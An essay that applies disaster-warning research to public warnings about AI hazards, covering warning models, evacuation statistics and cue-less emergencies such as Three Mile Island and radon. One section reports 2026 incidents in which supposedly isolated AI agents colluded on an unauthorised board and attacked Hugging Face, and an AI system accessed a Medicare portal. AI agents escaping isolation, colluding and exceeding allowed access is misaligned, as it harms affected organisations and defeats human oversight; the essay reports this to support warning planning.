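# Why AI hazards lack the cues that prompt people to act on disaster warnings, and which warning findings still apply

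## What disaster research knows about how people respond to warnings

Disaster warning research is the study of what people do when they learn that a hurricane, flood, toxic release or other danger may soon reach them. Social scientists have published on the subject since at least the 1950s. They define a warning as a message that a source sends through some channel to tell people at risk about a threat. Protective action is whatever a recipient then does to reduce the harm, such as driving inland, going down to the basement or, when the danger comes through computers, disconnecting a system.

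An AI hazard is a process by which an AI system could cause serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts outside its operators' control. An official writing a public warning plan for an AI emergency will find a large literature on storms and chemical spills but nothing of comparable size on AI. Some researchers think the older findings apply across hazards. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, reviewed the evidence for use in nuclear power plant accidents and concluded that the principles of response stay constant across floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals. On this account, people who receive warnings go through the same mental steps whatever the threat is. This leaves open how much information a given threat gives them at each step, and AI hazards may differ from tornadoes in that respect.

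### The Protective Action Decision Model

The Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) maps those steps in detail. Lindell and Perry (2012) revised it in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, drawing on decades of studies of evacuations and other emergency responses. To see how the model works, suppose a tornado warning goes out one spring evening for a town in Kansas. A mother is at home with her younger child, in a house with a basement. Her husband is across town, picking up their older child from football practice.

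Three kinds of information can prompt the mother to think about the threat. Environmental cues are sights, sounds or smells that signal the onset of a hazard. A tornado has strong ones in its funnel cloud and its roar, which survivors compare to a freight train. Social cues are other people's behaviour that an observer takes as evidence of danger, such as the family opposite running for their cellar. The third kind is warnings, which could reach her through the siren, an alert on her phone, the radio announcer or a call from her sister. Hazards differ in the environmental cues they give. People easily misread the retreat of the sea before a tsunami, and ionizing radiation gives no cue.

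A weather office can broadcast a warning to every household at once, or the warning can pass through broadcasters, employers and relatives. When it is passed along, some households get conflicting versions and others get none.

Before the mother can judge anything, the information must reach her (exposure), she must heed it (attention) and she must understand the words (comprehension). These steps are mostly automatic, and each can fail. Mileti and Peek note that wind or a noisy air conditioner can drown out a siren. Along parts of the Oregon coast, mountains block the government's weather-radio signal. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings went out on an English-language radio station and missed the residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Many people who do hear a message will not understand jargon such as "millirem" or "Saffir-Simpson Category", two examples from Lindell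 and Perry.

A person may understand a warning's literal meaning, but how she interprets it depends on her beliefs about the threat, about the protective actions open to her and about the other parties involved.

Disaster researchers measure perceived threat by asking whether people expect the event to kill or injure them, damage their home, or disrupt their work or school, rather than whether they feel a general sense of danger. Most studies find that people who expect worse effects are more likely to evacuate, though a few studies found no relation between expected effects and long-term precautions.

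Someone who receives a warning will have some idea whether a protective action, such as sheltering in the basement, works and how much money, time, effort, skill or help from others it requires. People tend to adopt measures they believe are effective. Researchers also expected cost and effort to deter people, but studies have found only small, statistically insignificant correlations. Lindell and Perry suggest this may be because the studies mostly asked about cheap measures. Cost could therefore still matter if a hospital or a bank is one day asked to disconnect its computers, which would be expensive.

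The other parties, whom Lindell and Perry call stakeholders, include government agencies, scientists, news media, employers and other households. People form views about how expert and trustworthy these parties are, and about who is responsible for protection. Few residents took precautions against earthquakes, which early research attributed to their belief that coping with earthquakes was mainly the federal government's job.

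With these beliefs in place, the mother works through five questions:

1. Is there a real threat that she needs to attend to? People try hard to go on seeing their surroundings as normal, so a warning can fail here even when they have understood it.
2. Does she need to protect herself and the child?
3. What could she do? Memory supplies the basement. Someone new to tornadoes would have to get the idea from the neighbours or from the warning itself.
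4. Which option is best? Carrying on as normal is always one of the options.
5. Does she have to do it now? Protective action uses up time and money that people would rather spend on something else, and they often put it off when the danger is already close.

If she cannot answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no, she looks for more information. She works out what she needs to know, where she could find it and whether she needs it immediately. She tries calling her husband. In many disasters the phone circuits are overloaded, so people turn to the mass media and whoever is nearby. She then goes through the questions again, using whatever she has learned.

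People who decide to evacuate may not leave right away, or at all. They may have no car, no safe road or nowhere to go, and a family whose members are in different places is unlikely to leave until they have met up or at least spoken.

Few people follow every step in this order. Lindell and Perry acknowledge that a source with enough credibility or power can get people to leave an area without explanation. When a warning comes from an ordinary source, each step it neglects adds ambiguity, which delays people's response. In the worst case, people keep alternating between searching for information and deciding what to do until it is too late to act.

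Lindell and Perry call panic rare and blame poor responses to warnings more often on poor information than on poor thinking. Mileti and Peek say people panic only in very particular circumstances, when they are in a closed room with an immediate and obvious source of death and there is plainly not enough time for everyone to escape through the exit. They consider the belief that the public will panic harmful, because officials who hold it are reluctant to tell the public the truth.

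### Milling and the delay before action

Researchers use the term "milling" for people's search for confirmation before they act on a warning. The US National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a committee's review of the warning literature, describes milling as a near-universal response, whatever the hazard, delivery technology or source. Mileti and Peek likewise call it a myth that people act on the first warning. People ring relatives, look at what the neighbours are doing and turn on the television, and they may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning unless the message explains why they must move at once.

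The gap also grows because people need time to prepare, by filling the car or packing food and clothes. They are also less likely to act until the immediate family is together, so the mother in Kansas may well watch for her husband's car while the time to shelter runs out.

Milling delays protective action, but Lindell and Perry note that people who succeed in confirming a warning can become more likely to comply with it. Mileti and Peek therefore advise officials to supply the confirmation people will look for anyway, by repeating the message often, sending it over several channels and having more than one spokesperson deliver the same content. Both points depend on people finding something that agrees with the warning, as they often will in a tornado when they look at the sky.

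How long people search for more information depends on how much time they think they have. In hurricanes, they move faster as landfall approaches. For tornadoes, the National Academies committee reports that the best lead time is between 15 minutes and a little over 30, and that with much more warning people are less likely to follow the guidance promptly. When people know where a hazard will strike but not when, they keep checking for a while. After Mount St. Helens first erupted ash and steam, many nearby residents listened to the radio four or more times a day. When there is no deadline, as with an earthquake forecast that covers the next thirty years, people mostly drift into passive monitoring. If a warning about an AI hazard could not give a time of impact, people would probably respond more as they do to the earthquake forecast than to a tornado warning.

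### What an effective message contains

Researchers largely agree on what a warning should contain. The National Academies committee lists the same five topics as Mileti and Peek, who wrote the examples in the table for their article on nuclear accidents.

| Content | What recipients need to learn | Illustration from Mileti and Peek |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | What to do and how to do it | Drive north on a named highway to a named town; people without cars walk to the nearest elementary school for a bus |
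| Time | When to start and by when to finish | Be past the county line by 9:45 p.m., since conditions at the plant will not be serious before 10:00 |
| Location | Who is at risk and who is not, with boundaries that people know | The streets that bound the affected area, and the reason why the rest of the city is safe |
| Hazard and consequences | What is happening and how it could hurt people | Rising pressure may cause an explosion and let radioactive material drift downwind like a cloud |
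| Source | Who stands behind the message | The mayor and the head of civil defense, after conferring with university scientists, the nuclear regulator and the local Red Cross |

These topics support one another. A driver who knows that the danger is in the air understands why she should close the car windows. Mileti and Peek hold that people are likely to follow an instruction only if the message gives a reason that makes sense to them. Telling people outside the danger area that they are safe helps keep some of them from leaving too and blocking the roads for those who need them.

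There is some evidence on which parts of a short warning matter most. A team at START, a research consortium, tested alerts for mobile phones and found that guidance and the time left until impact played major roles, relative to the other elements, in whether people understood the advice, believed it and could decide what to do. The team also found that alerts would be more effective if they gave the time left until impact instead of the time the alert expired, which was the practice then.

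Style matters as well as content. A good warning is clear and uses words most people know. It is specific about the danger, the area, the time and the action, and if officials don't know a detail, they can say exactly what they don't know. It is accurate, because people who suspect they aren't hearing the whole truth may stop believing the source altogether. It is also consistent, both within itself and with earlier messages. When the facts change, officials should repeat what they last said, say what is different and explain why. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83 percent of the evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

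The remaining style finding, certainty, needs more care because it can be misread as advice to bluff. Mileti and Peek recommend that officials be firm about what they do and don't know, and about what people should do. In their example, officials say that nobody can know whether the reactor will explode, but that they have decided to recommend evacuation for everyone within two miles. The National Academies committee adds that good messages explain that experts agree on the protective action even while the physical details are changing, an approach that works well for hazards on which experts do agree.

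It is less clear how long a warning should be. Mileti and Peek, writing before phone alerts existed, found no evidence anywhere in the literature of a warning too long to hold people's attention. American phone alerts at first allowed 90 characters, and in 2016 regulators raised the limit to 360. When researchers showed people mock alerts of 90 characters and mock tweets of 140 about an unfamiliar hazard, the most common first reaction was confusion, fear and a wish to know more. Most participants could not tell whether the hazard would affect them and would have looked for more information before acting. Other research suggests that people under stress read only a few words of such a message and are unlikely to open a link. Very short alerts therefore seem to cause milling, but it is not clear that people would read longer ones on a phone.

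### How strongly warnings and cues go with evacuation

The most complete figures on how people respond to warnings come from hurricane research. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2014), which Lindell supervised, begins with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covers 35 studies of real evacuations and 11 that asked people what they would do in a hypothetical storm. Huang, Lindell and Prater later published a larger meta-analysis, *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (2016), which covers 38 studies of real evacuations and 11 of hypothetical storms. Because the two meta-analyses pool different sets of studies, their figures are not interchangeable. The coefficients that follow are all from the thesis.

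Huang searched for English-language research published between 1991 and 2012 and found 30 usable articles, several of which reported more than one study. He converted each study's result into a correlation coefficient, *r*, and then averaged the coefficients, giving more weight to studies with more respondents:

mean *r* = Σ(*n*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ) / Σ*n*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the correlation in study *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of people in that study. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things show no tendency to rise and fall together. Huang follows the usual convention, in which .1 is a small effect, .3 a medium one and .5 a large one.

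In a hypothetical survey where half of all households received a warning and half of all households left, a correlation of .1 between being warned and leaving would mean that 55 percent of warned households left, compared with 45 percent of unwarned households. At .3, the figures would be 65 and 35 percent, and at .5, they would be 75 and 25 percent.

| What households received, saw or lived with | Studies of real evacuations | Respondents | Mean *r* | 95% confidence interval |
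|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 | 16,706 | .36 | .31 to .42 |
| Peers evacuating (social cue) | 8 | 3,729 | .32 | .24 to .40 |
| Businesses closing (social cue) | 2 | 1,069 | .20 | .12 to .28 |
| Home in a risk area | 18 | 12,883 | .17 | .09 to .24 |
| Storm conditions (environmental cue) | 2 | 1,069 | .17 | .09 to .25 |

Official warnings have the highest average correlation with evacuation, .36. In the invented survey, that would mean that 68 percent of warned households left and 32 percent of the others did. Fourteen of the 16 studies found a significant positive effect, which is good evidence that warnings and departures go together. The exact figure is less trustworthy, because Huang counts anything from a hurricane watch to a mandatory evacuation order as an official warning, and the association varies widely between studies. He estimates that the middle 80 percent of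 true effects lie between .16 and .57. The seven studies that reported plain correlations average only .25. The rest reported regression results or odds ratios, which Huang had to convert. In four hypothetical studies the average was .15, so people who imagine a storm seem to give official warnings less weight than people who face one. That gap matters to a planner who tests AI warnings on volunteers with an invented scenario.

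Seeing peers leave is associated with evacuating nearly as strongly as receiving an official warning is, and more consistently, since all eight studies found the association.

The evidence in the table is too limited to show that warnings have twice the effect of environmental cues. Only two studies of real evacuations measured storm conditions, and Huang's rule is that a pooled figure needs at least six studies before it means much. The figures could also understate the effect of cues, because if every household in a town sees the same black sky, the sky cannot correlate with who leaves and who stays, however much it frightens them.

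The figures also don't show that warnings work without cues. The households in these studies received official warnings as a storm approached their coast, and many could also see the weather, the traffic and the shuttered shops. The National Academies committee reports that people are more likely to accept the need for action when something in their surroundings reinforces the message. Mileti and Peek likewise remark that it is hard to get people to believe a flood warning on a sunny day. The .36 therefore measures the strength of warnings that often came with cues, and no one can separate the cues' contribution from it. For someone planning AI warnings, this is the most important gap in the hurricane evidence.

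Huang and colleagues' 2016 article again found consistent effects for official warnings, risk area, storm conditions and other people's behaviour, and also for living in a mobile home and expecting severe personal harm. Findings agree less on who evacuates. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a meta-analysis of 36 studies from 1999 to 2018, found that Hispanic residents differed from others in their evacuation, whereas Huang's average effect for Hispanic ethnicity was zero. Such results evidently depend on which studies are included.

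Nearly all of this work has other limits. The results are correlations, and because officials send evacuation orders to the places in most danger, a household that received one usually had more to fear even without it. Researchers typically survey households after the storm, and someone who left may remember the order better than a neighbour who stayed. Some surveys begin before the storm. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, described on PreventionWeb one that reached more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall and questioned them again four to six weeks later. Most of the households studied were American, and they faced a familiar kind of storm that forecasters can usually see coming days ahead.

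### Four questions for each finding

A planner could respond to these limits by distrusting the whole literature, or could accept Mileti and Peek's view that people respond to all hazards alike and copy the hurricane plan. Both courses skip the work of finding out why each result held. Four questions, asked of one finding at a time, do that work:

1. What did the finding depend on? It may have needed a storm that people could see, for instance, or a weather service that had nothing to sell.
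2. Does an AI emergency supply that condition? The answer can vary from one AI emergency to another.
3. If it does not, what happened with other hazards that lacked the same condition? Past cases have to stand in for the AI evidence that does not yet exist.
4. Should the planner therefore keep the finding, change it or drop it?

The planner can keep the advice to use plain words, because it depends only on having recipients who need to understand the message, and an AI emergency will have those. The advice to tell people that experts agree on the protective action is harder to judge. It fails the second question whenever experts disagree, and whether to change it or drop it then depends on how warnings fared in earlier emergencies when scientists disagreed in public.

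## Warning about a hazard that cannot be seen, heard or smelled

Hurricane researchers could not separate the effect of official warnings from the effect of the weather, because many of the households they studied experienced both. In an AI emergency, people may get a warning but no cues from their surroundings. Judging how much that matters requires knowing what a cue does for someone who has just received a warning, and how people have behaved in emergencies without cues.

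### What a cue adds to a warning

When a tornado siren sounds in Kansas, a mother can look out of the window. If she sees a funnel cloud, she has confirmation independent of the weather office. She can also see that the tornado is heading for her street, and roughly how long she has. She no longer needs to ring her sister to check the warning, so she stops milling and takes her child down to the basement. Mileti and Peek report that cues affect whether people understand a warning, believe it, apply it to themselves and act on it.

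Cues also help when there is no warning. In the PADM, someone who sees a funnel cloud before the siren sounds can start deciding at once, and Lindell and Perry count her lead time from that moment. Afterwards, she can see that the tornado has gone. If a hazard gives no cues, people depend on officials to tell them both that it exists and that it has passed.

The model implies that people without cues will spend longer seeking information, because they have to ask others about whatever they cannot check themselves. It does not predict what they will decide. Normal-looking surroundings could persuade them to stay, as a sunny day does when officials warn of a flood. But surroundings look the same with or without dangerous radiation, and people who realise this may leave as a precaution.

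### Three hazards without cues

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began early on Wednesday 28 March 1979. According to WHYY's *40 years later, the prospect of a Three Mile Island-related evacuation*, some families left that day. On Friday, Governor Dick Thornburgh went on television and advised pregnant women and preschool-aged children within five miles of the plant to leave.

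The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a research firm, Mountain West, find out how many people left. Budnitz (1980), in *Research Information Letter # 82*, summarised the results for colleagues at the commission. The firm telephoned about 1,500 households in July and August 1979, with quotas of 450 within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles, 200 between ten and fifteen, and the rest farther out. It estimated that 144,000 people had left, about 39 percent of everyone within fifteen miles. They travelled 100 miles on average, stayed away for five days and mostly lodged with friends or relatives. The average household that evacuated spent $198. Other surveys produced somewhat larger estimates of the number who left.

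More than ten people left for every one whom officials had advised to go, which looks like a large overreaction. Some of the excess was predictable from the advice, because families prefer to leave together. If a governor asks a mother and her toddler to go, the father and older children can be expected to go too. But this cannot explain most of the excess, because the survey counted evacuees from an area with three times the radius of the advisory area.

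The official statements explain more. On the Thursday, Thornburgh said there was no cause for alarm, including for pregnant women and little children, according to a press report that Dickinson College has put online. A day later he advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave. Residents could not check which statement was right, and a household that trusted neither could protect itself by visiting relatives for a couple of hundred dollars. Those who did so were not obviously reasoning badly. Some people asked someone they knew. Mileti and Peek cite a study in which residents who knew an employee of Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, were less likely to evacuate, though these residents may already have thought better of nuclear power.

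People near the plant did have social cues. 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, describes sirens and traffic jams, so anyone still at home could see that others were leaving.

Radon, a colourless, odourless gas that seeps out of the ground into houses, is also a source of ionizing radiation. Breathing it for years raises the risk of lung cancer. A household can test for it with an inexpensive kit and can usually fix a problem with better ventilation under the floor. American health authorities have urged people to test their homes since the 1980s, but people have done little in response.

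One reason, according to the PADM, is that people put off precautions when they have no deadline. An approaching storm eventually ends the delay for hurricanes and floods, but radon brings no such deadline. The cancer appears many years later, and a patient cannot tell it from lung cancer with another cause. Lindell and Perry also describe "hazard intrusiveness", which is how often everyday events, conversations and the news bring a hazard to mind. People who think about earthquakes more often are more likely to have prepared for them. The plant was hard to forget around Harrisburg in the spring of 1979, whereas a family with radon in the basement can go for years without thinking about it.

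The third case involved a warning about a danger that did not exist. On 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed the message "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii. Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill". An emergency worker had sent it by mistake, and the authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. There was no missile to produce cues, so people had only the warning to respond to.

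DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'*, surveyed people about what they did after the alert. According to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's press account of the study, most respondents did not shelter at once, but checked news outlets and social media and tried to find out what other people were doing. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the results can't establish what share of Hawaii's population behaved this way. Recruiting this way probably also exaggerates the role of social media. Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, quickly posted that the alert was an error, and 16 percent of respondents said they had seen and shared her post. That figure might well have been lower in a random sample.

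Separate interviews by Jennifer Trivedi, of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, support this. She arrived two days after the alert and found that the most common reaction had been confusion. Almost nobody used the word "panic". People told her they had not known where to shelter, whether to fetch their children from school or whether public fallout shelters existed. The university estimates that they would have had perhaps 20 minutes in a real attack, so anyone still looking for confirmation when the correction came would have been too late.

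The missing cues do not fully explain this. The message had fewer than 90 characters and left out how to shelter, how long people had and who was warning them. Those omissions would have caused milling even if something had been visible in the sky. But respondents' accounts suggest that cues also mattered. Sarah DeYoung, who led the study, said people had wanted several cues to validate the warning.

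Respondents also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. DeYoung noted that false alarms generally do not lead people to disregard later warnings, so the false alert may have reduced trust only in missile warnings. People in Hawaii may also have trusted tsunami warnings more all along, because tsunamis have struck the islands before. The researchers surveyed people only after the alert, so they could not tell which explanation was right. If the first is right, an agency that warns about both storms and AI hazards might not lose much trust in its storm warnings after a false AI alarm, but people would be less likely to trust its next AI warning.

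### Why the responses differed

Three Mile Island and radon make the most useful comparison because both involved ionizing radiation, which people cannot see, hear or smell. At Three Mile Island, far more people acted than officials had advised, while far fewer did so for radon. A planner therefore cannot predict from the lack of cues alone whether the public will ignore an AI warning or overreact to it.

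Dread is one possible explanation. The National Academies committee reports that people respond faster to dreaded hazards, such as nuclear power and chemical accidents, than to known ones. This would fit the evacuation, but it fits radon poorly unless people dread reactors rather than radiation. The committee's source is a 1992 book by Lindell and Perry, who were more cautious in their 2012 article. There they write that it is not completely obvious how dread relates to responses to imminent threats.

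Whether an event has occurred seems to matter more than whether people can sense the hazard. At Three Mile Island and in Hawaii, something had happened that day, and people who heard about it immediately began deciding what to do or looking for information. Radon campaigns don't announce an event, and most people never get as far as deciding what to do about radon.

People's next steps seem to have depended on whether they knew of an action they could take. Residents near the plant had cars and relatives, and could leave without much difficulty. In Hawaii the alert told people to shelter, but many did not know where, so they kept looking for information. The contradictory statements in Pennsylvania probably led more people to leave, since leaving was the cautious choice and most households could manage it.

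This interpretation rests on only three cases, which differ in many other ways, including the decade and the quality of the surveys. If it applies to AI, a general announcement that AI systems have become more dangerous would probably meet the same response as the radon campaigns. An urgent alert with no clear instruction would probably cause the kind of confusion Trivedi found in Hawaii. If officials contradicted one another about, say, the safety of online banking, many people who were in no danger might withdraw their cash, because doing so is easy and feels safe.

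### Whether AI hazards really lack cues

Two incidents from 2026 support the premise that people cannot perceive an AI hazard. Both left their traces in logs, the records that computer systems keep of what programs and users do.

The first incident began during a test of the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. Agents from OpenAI, a frontier developer, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, according to METR. In the second incident, an AI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

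| Incident | Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | The agents carried out the attack | 0 to 2 |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it | 5 |
| | 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them | 9 |
| | 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published their reports | 46 |
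| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The access took place | 0 |
| | 10 September | The Australian government received a report of it | 84 |

The attack at Hugging Face was over before the company disclosed it, and the developer whose agents were responsible took another four days to establish that they were. The public could have learned of the danger only from people with access to the logs, whereas a tornado of similar importance would have had thousands of witnesses.

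The same was true of the officials who would have had to issue a warning. Mileti and Peek describe a similar dependence at nuclear plants, where the plant's staff detect the problem but state or local officials usually decide whether to warn, so the operator must first notify those officials. Federal agencies require nuclear plants to have dedicated communication systems for this, because ordinary telephone lines can fail or be busy. In the Medicare case, the equivalent step was complete only after 84 days. Some of that time may have passed before anyone noticed the access, and some between noticing it and reporting it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay and stricter reporting rules would shorten the second, but better wording in a public warning could not have made up for either.

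These incidents are a poor guide to some AI emergencies, because some AI hazards would disrupt things that people use. People would notice power cuts, empty bank accounts or a chatbot behaving strangely. The table below sets out what people would be likely to notice for each hazard. Its entries are judgements, since most of these emergencies have not happened.

| AI hazard | What people might notice | When | What would remain unclear |
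|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system enters networks and copies data or hides there | Nothing | Possibly never | Whether anything has happened |
| An AI-run attack disables electricity, payments or hospital computers | The service stops | When the harm begins | Whether the cause is AI, human criminals or an ordinary fault |
| AI-run fraud or impersonation | Missing money, or a caller who gets a detail wrong | Often after the loss | Whether other people are victims too |
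| A widely used AI service malfunctions | Strange answers or actions | At once, for its users | Whether the fault is dangerous |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological or chemical weapon | Illness, or in some cases a smell | After the release | Whether AI played any part |

The objection is most convincing for malfunctions, because the people who need to stop using the service see the cue themselves, and see it early. It is also somewhat convincing for biological and chemical weapons. Any cues come from the disease or the chemical, and people can protect themselves without knowing that AI was involved, so existing plans for outbreaks and toxic releases should mostly work.

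In an attack on essential services, people would notice that their cards had stopped working. But this cue would come with the damage, too late for a hospital that needed to disconnect its computers beforehand. It would also be ambiguous, like the retreat of the sea before a tsunami, because payment systems often fail for ordinary reasons. Someone who has heard no warning will probably blame the bank, and someone who has heard one may take an unrelated fault as proof that the attack has reached them.

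A planner can reduce this ambiguity by describing the cue in the warning. If the technical evidence allows it, officials who expect attacks on payment systems could give people a list of symptoms to check, showing which would point to an attack and which would not. This does not help with an AI system hiding in a network, the hazard that the two incidents of 2026 most resemble, because a warning about it would have to work without any cue.

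### What could stand in for a cue

Instrument readings are the obvious substitute for sensory cues, and officials tried them at Three Mile Island. Local newspapers printed radiation counts from schools near the plant. In one report, also online at Dickinson College, the count was below normal at a school about four miles from the plant and slightly above normal at the high school. A man named Lyter said that normal fluctuations ran that high, that students had recorded far higher readings after a Chinese nuclear weapons test, and that he would worry only if the counter reached 1,000 counts per minute. A state official made a similar comparison for milk. He said one sample out of seven contained iodine at 20 picocuries per litre, compared with hundreds after a Chinese bomb test several years earlier.

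These explanations were good because they gave readers a normal range, a comparison and, in Lyter's case, a level at which to start worrying. About two in five people within fifteen miles still left. Nobody measured whether the readings reassured anyone, and more people might have left without them, but they plainly did not persuade everyone to stay once the governor had changed his advice. A low reading on Thursday also can't show whether the reactor will release more radiation on Friday.

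Published readings would be harder to use for an AI hazard. Officials could report how many computer systems an AI agent had entered, or the amount of unusual network traffic, but most people do not know what number would be normal, and there is no agreed level at which they should act. A single dramatic figure, such as METR's count of 70,000 messages and files, shows that something large happened, but a household or a hospital cannot judge from it whether it is in danger.

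A test that recipients can run on their own equipment would come closer to a cue, because it would show whether they themselves are affected. Computer security teams already circulate lists of technical traces that an organisation can look for in its own logs. Attaching such a list to a warning would let a hospital check whether the intruder had reached it, much as a radon kit lets a family check its own basement. Radon kits are cheap and give a personal result, but most people targeted by the radon campaigns did not use them, so officials would have to tell organisations to run the check and by what time. If the intruder leaves new traces, an organisation could find nothing and wrongly conclude that it is safe. The warning should therefore include instructions for what to do after a negative result.

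Another substitute is confirmation from someone other than the original source. People in Hawaii looked for this, and some found it in Gabbard's post. At Three Mile Island, President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to coordinate the response, and official statements became more consistent after he arrived. Mileti and Peek recommend naming a mix of scientists, reputable organisations and public officials as the source of a warning, because people find different sources credible.

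For an AI hazard, a second source is worth much more if it has examined the evidence. A minister who repeats what a company has told her adds authority but has checked nothing, which matters particularly when the company has a stake in the outcome. METR did check what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack, but its investigation appeared 46 days after the attack began. An emergency warning might need such a check within hours, which is possible only if the government and the frontier developers agree in advance who may see the logs, and if the reviewers practise reading them quickly. A first review could cover only whether the intrusion is real and whether it is still going on, leaving the harder question of how it happened for later.

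After the Hawaii alert, DeYoung recommended sending official warnings through more channels than the phone alert system. Mileti and Peek cite several studies in which using more than one channel improved people's understanding, belief and response. But the mistaken Hawaii alert went out on television and radio as well as on phones, and it was wrong on all of them. When several channels carry one agency's message, people are more likely to hear it and take it seriously. The channels do not provide independent evidence the way a funnel cloud does, so a planner should not count them as separate confirmation.

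None of these substitutes has been shown to replace an environmental cue. The case for using them is that people will look for confirmation anyway, and it is better that they find something accurate.

### What to keep and what to change

For AI hazards that produce no cues, planners should still expect people to mill, or look for confirmation, before they act, and should assume that this will take longer than it does in a tornado. No one has measured how much longer. The main change is to the advice that officials should supply confirmation. In a storm, official confirmation adds to what people can see for themselves, but in a quiet AI intrusion it is nearly all they will have, so the first message should name the body that has checked the evidence and include a test where one exists. If the protective action takes hours, as disconnecting a hospital's computers might, officials need to issue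 the warning earlier to allow for the extra searching, so they must also hear from the developer sooner.

The advice on guidance needs strengthening for hazards that people cannot perceive. Water contamination is a useful precedent, because people often cannot tell whether their tap water is safe. Lindell and Perry criticise notices that tell people to boil drinking water without explaining whether they also need boiled water for making ice, brushing their teeth or washing vegetables. People who can see a flood can work out which road to avoid, but people who cannot perceive the danger need a full list of what is safe and what is not. After an AI intrusion, this list might cover accounts, devices and services. Such a list might also have reduced the number of people who left homes well outside the advisory area at Three Mile Island.

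Planners should stop relying on people to see for themselves when to act, as they do when they advise leaving if the water starts to rise. For a quiet intrusion, the message has to state when to act by and when the next official update will come, even when there is nothing new to report. Officials also have to announce when the emergency is over and explain why they think so. Evacuees from Three Mile Island stayed away for five days on average, and nothing they could see, hear or smell around their homes would have shown them when to return.

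## Reading danger from how other people behave

When nothing in their surroundings confirms a warning, people can still judge the danger by how others behave. In hurricanes, seeing peers leave is correlated with evacuating nearly as strongly as receiving an official warning is, so social cues might partly substitute for a visible sign of danger such as a funnel cloud. But people can copy only the protective action they can see, and if everyone seems to be carrying on as usual, they will take that as a reason to doubt the warning.

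### The smoke-filled room

In a well-known 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in a questionnaire in a room while smoke came in through a vent. Seventy-five percent of the participants who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors instructed to stay calm.

Someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups of three, or 38 percent. The drop from 75 percent understates the effect of being in a group, because any of three people could have made the report. If each had been as likely to do so as a person alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

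The experimenters then asked the people who had stayed silent what they had been thinking, and *Beyond fire alarms* (Katja Grace, 2021) quotes the experimenters' account of the answers. All of these participants said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost everyone claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. A planner who surveys the public after an emergency should therefore expect people to underestimate how much their neighbours influenced them.

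Latané and Darley thought that people who saw others looking relaxed concluded the smoke was harmless. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when everyone in a group misreads everyone else in this way. Miller (2023) describes it as a shared error in people's impressions of their peers. Embarrassment is another possible explanation, since someone may suspect a fire but not want to look frightened.

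Neither explanation fits another of the pair's 1968 experiments very well. Participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Those who believed four others could also hear it were much less likely to help than those who believed they were the only one, even though the others could not see how they responded. Each may have assumed somebody else was dealing with it. Darley and Latané rejected the popular view that apathy keeps witnesses from helping in an emergency.

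### An alarm with no smoke

A warning about a quiet AI intrusion would be more like a fire alarm ringing in a room without smoke. Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested how people respond to such an alarm in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*. They told 150 volunteers, whose average age was 21, that the study was about visual attention. Ten minutes into a dull picture-matching task, a fire alarm went off. A third of the volunteers were alone, a third stood beside an actor who looked at the alarm and walked out, and a third stood beside an actor who glanced at it, went on with the task, and shrugged if asked what to do. Half of the volunteers did this in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, where the actor was computer-generated.

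The table shows how many left. The figures for each room follow from the totals and odds ratios that Kinateder and Warren report.

| Companion | Left the real room | Left the virtual room | Both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked out | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 38 of 50 |
| None | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 26 of 50 |
| Ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 9 of 50 |

In the real room, 68 percent of people left when the alarm was their only cue. The share rose to 92 percent with a companion who walked out and fell to 12 percent with one who stayed. A single stranger who kept working undid most of the effect of a siren and flashing lights. The groups were small, though, and the virtual-room results don't support the conclusion that inaction spreads more easily than action.

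Volunteers' ratings of how much danger they had been in did not differ significantly between the three conditions and did not help predict who left. The companion may have changed what people did without changing how dangerous they thought the situation was. That would be hard to reconcile with the PADM, in which cues affect behaviour by changing perceptions. But the volunteers rated the danger afterwards, when they already knew whether they had left.

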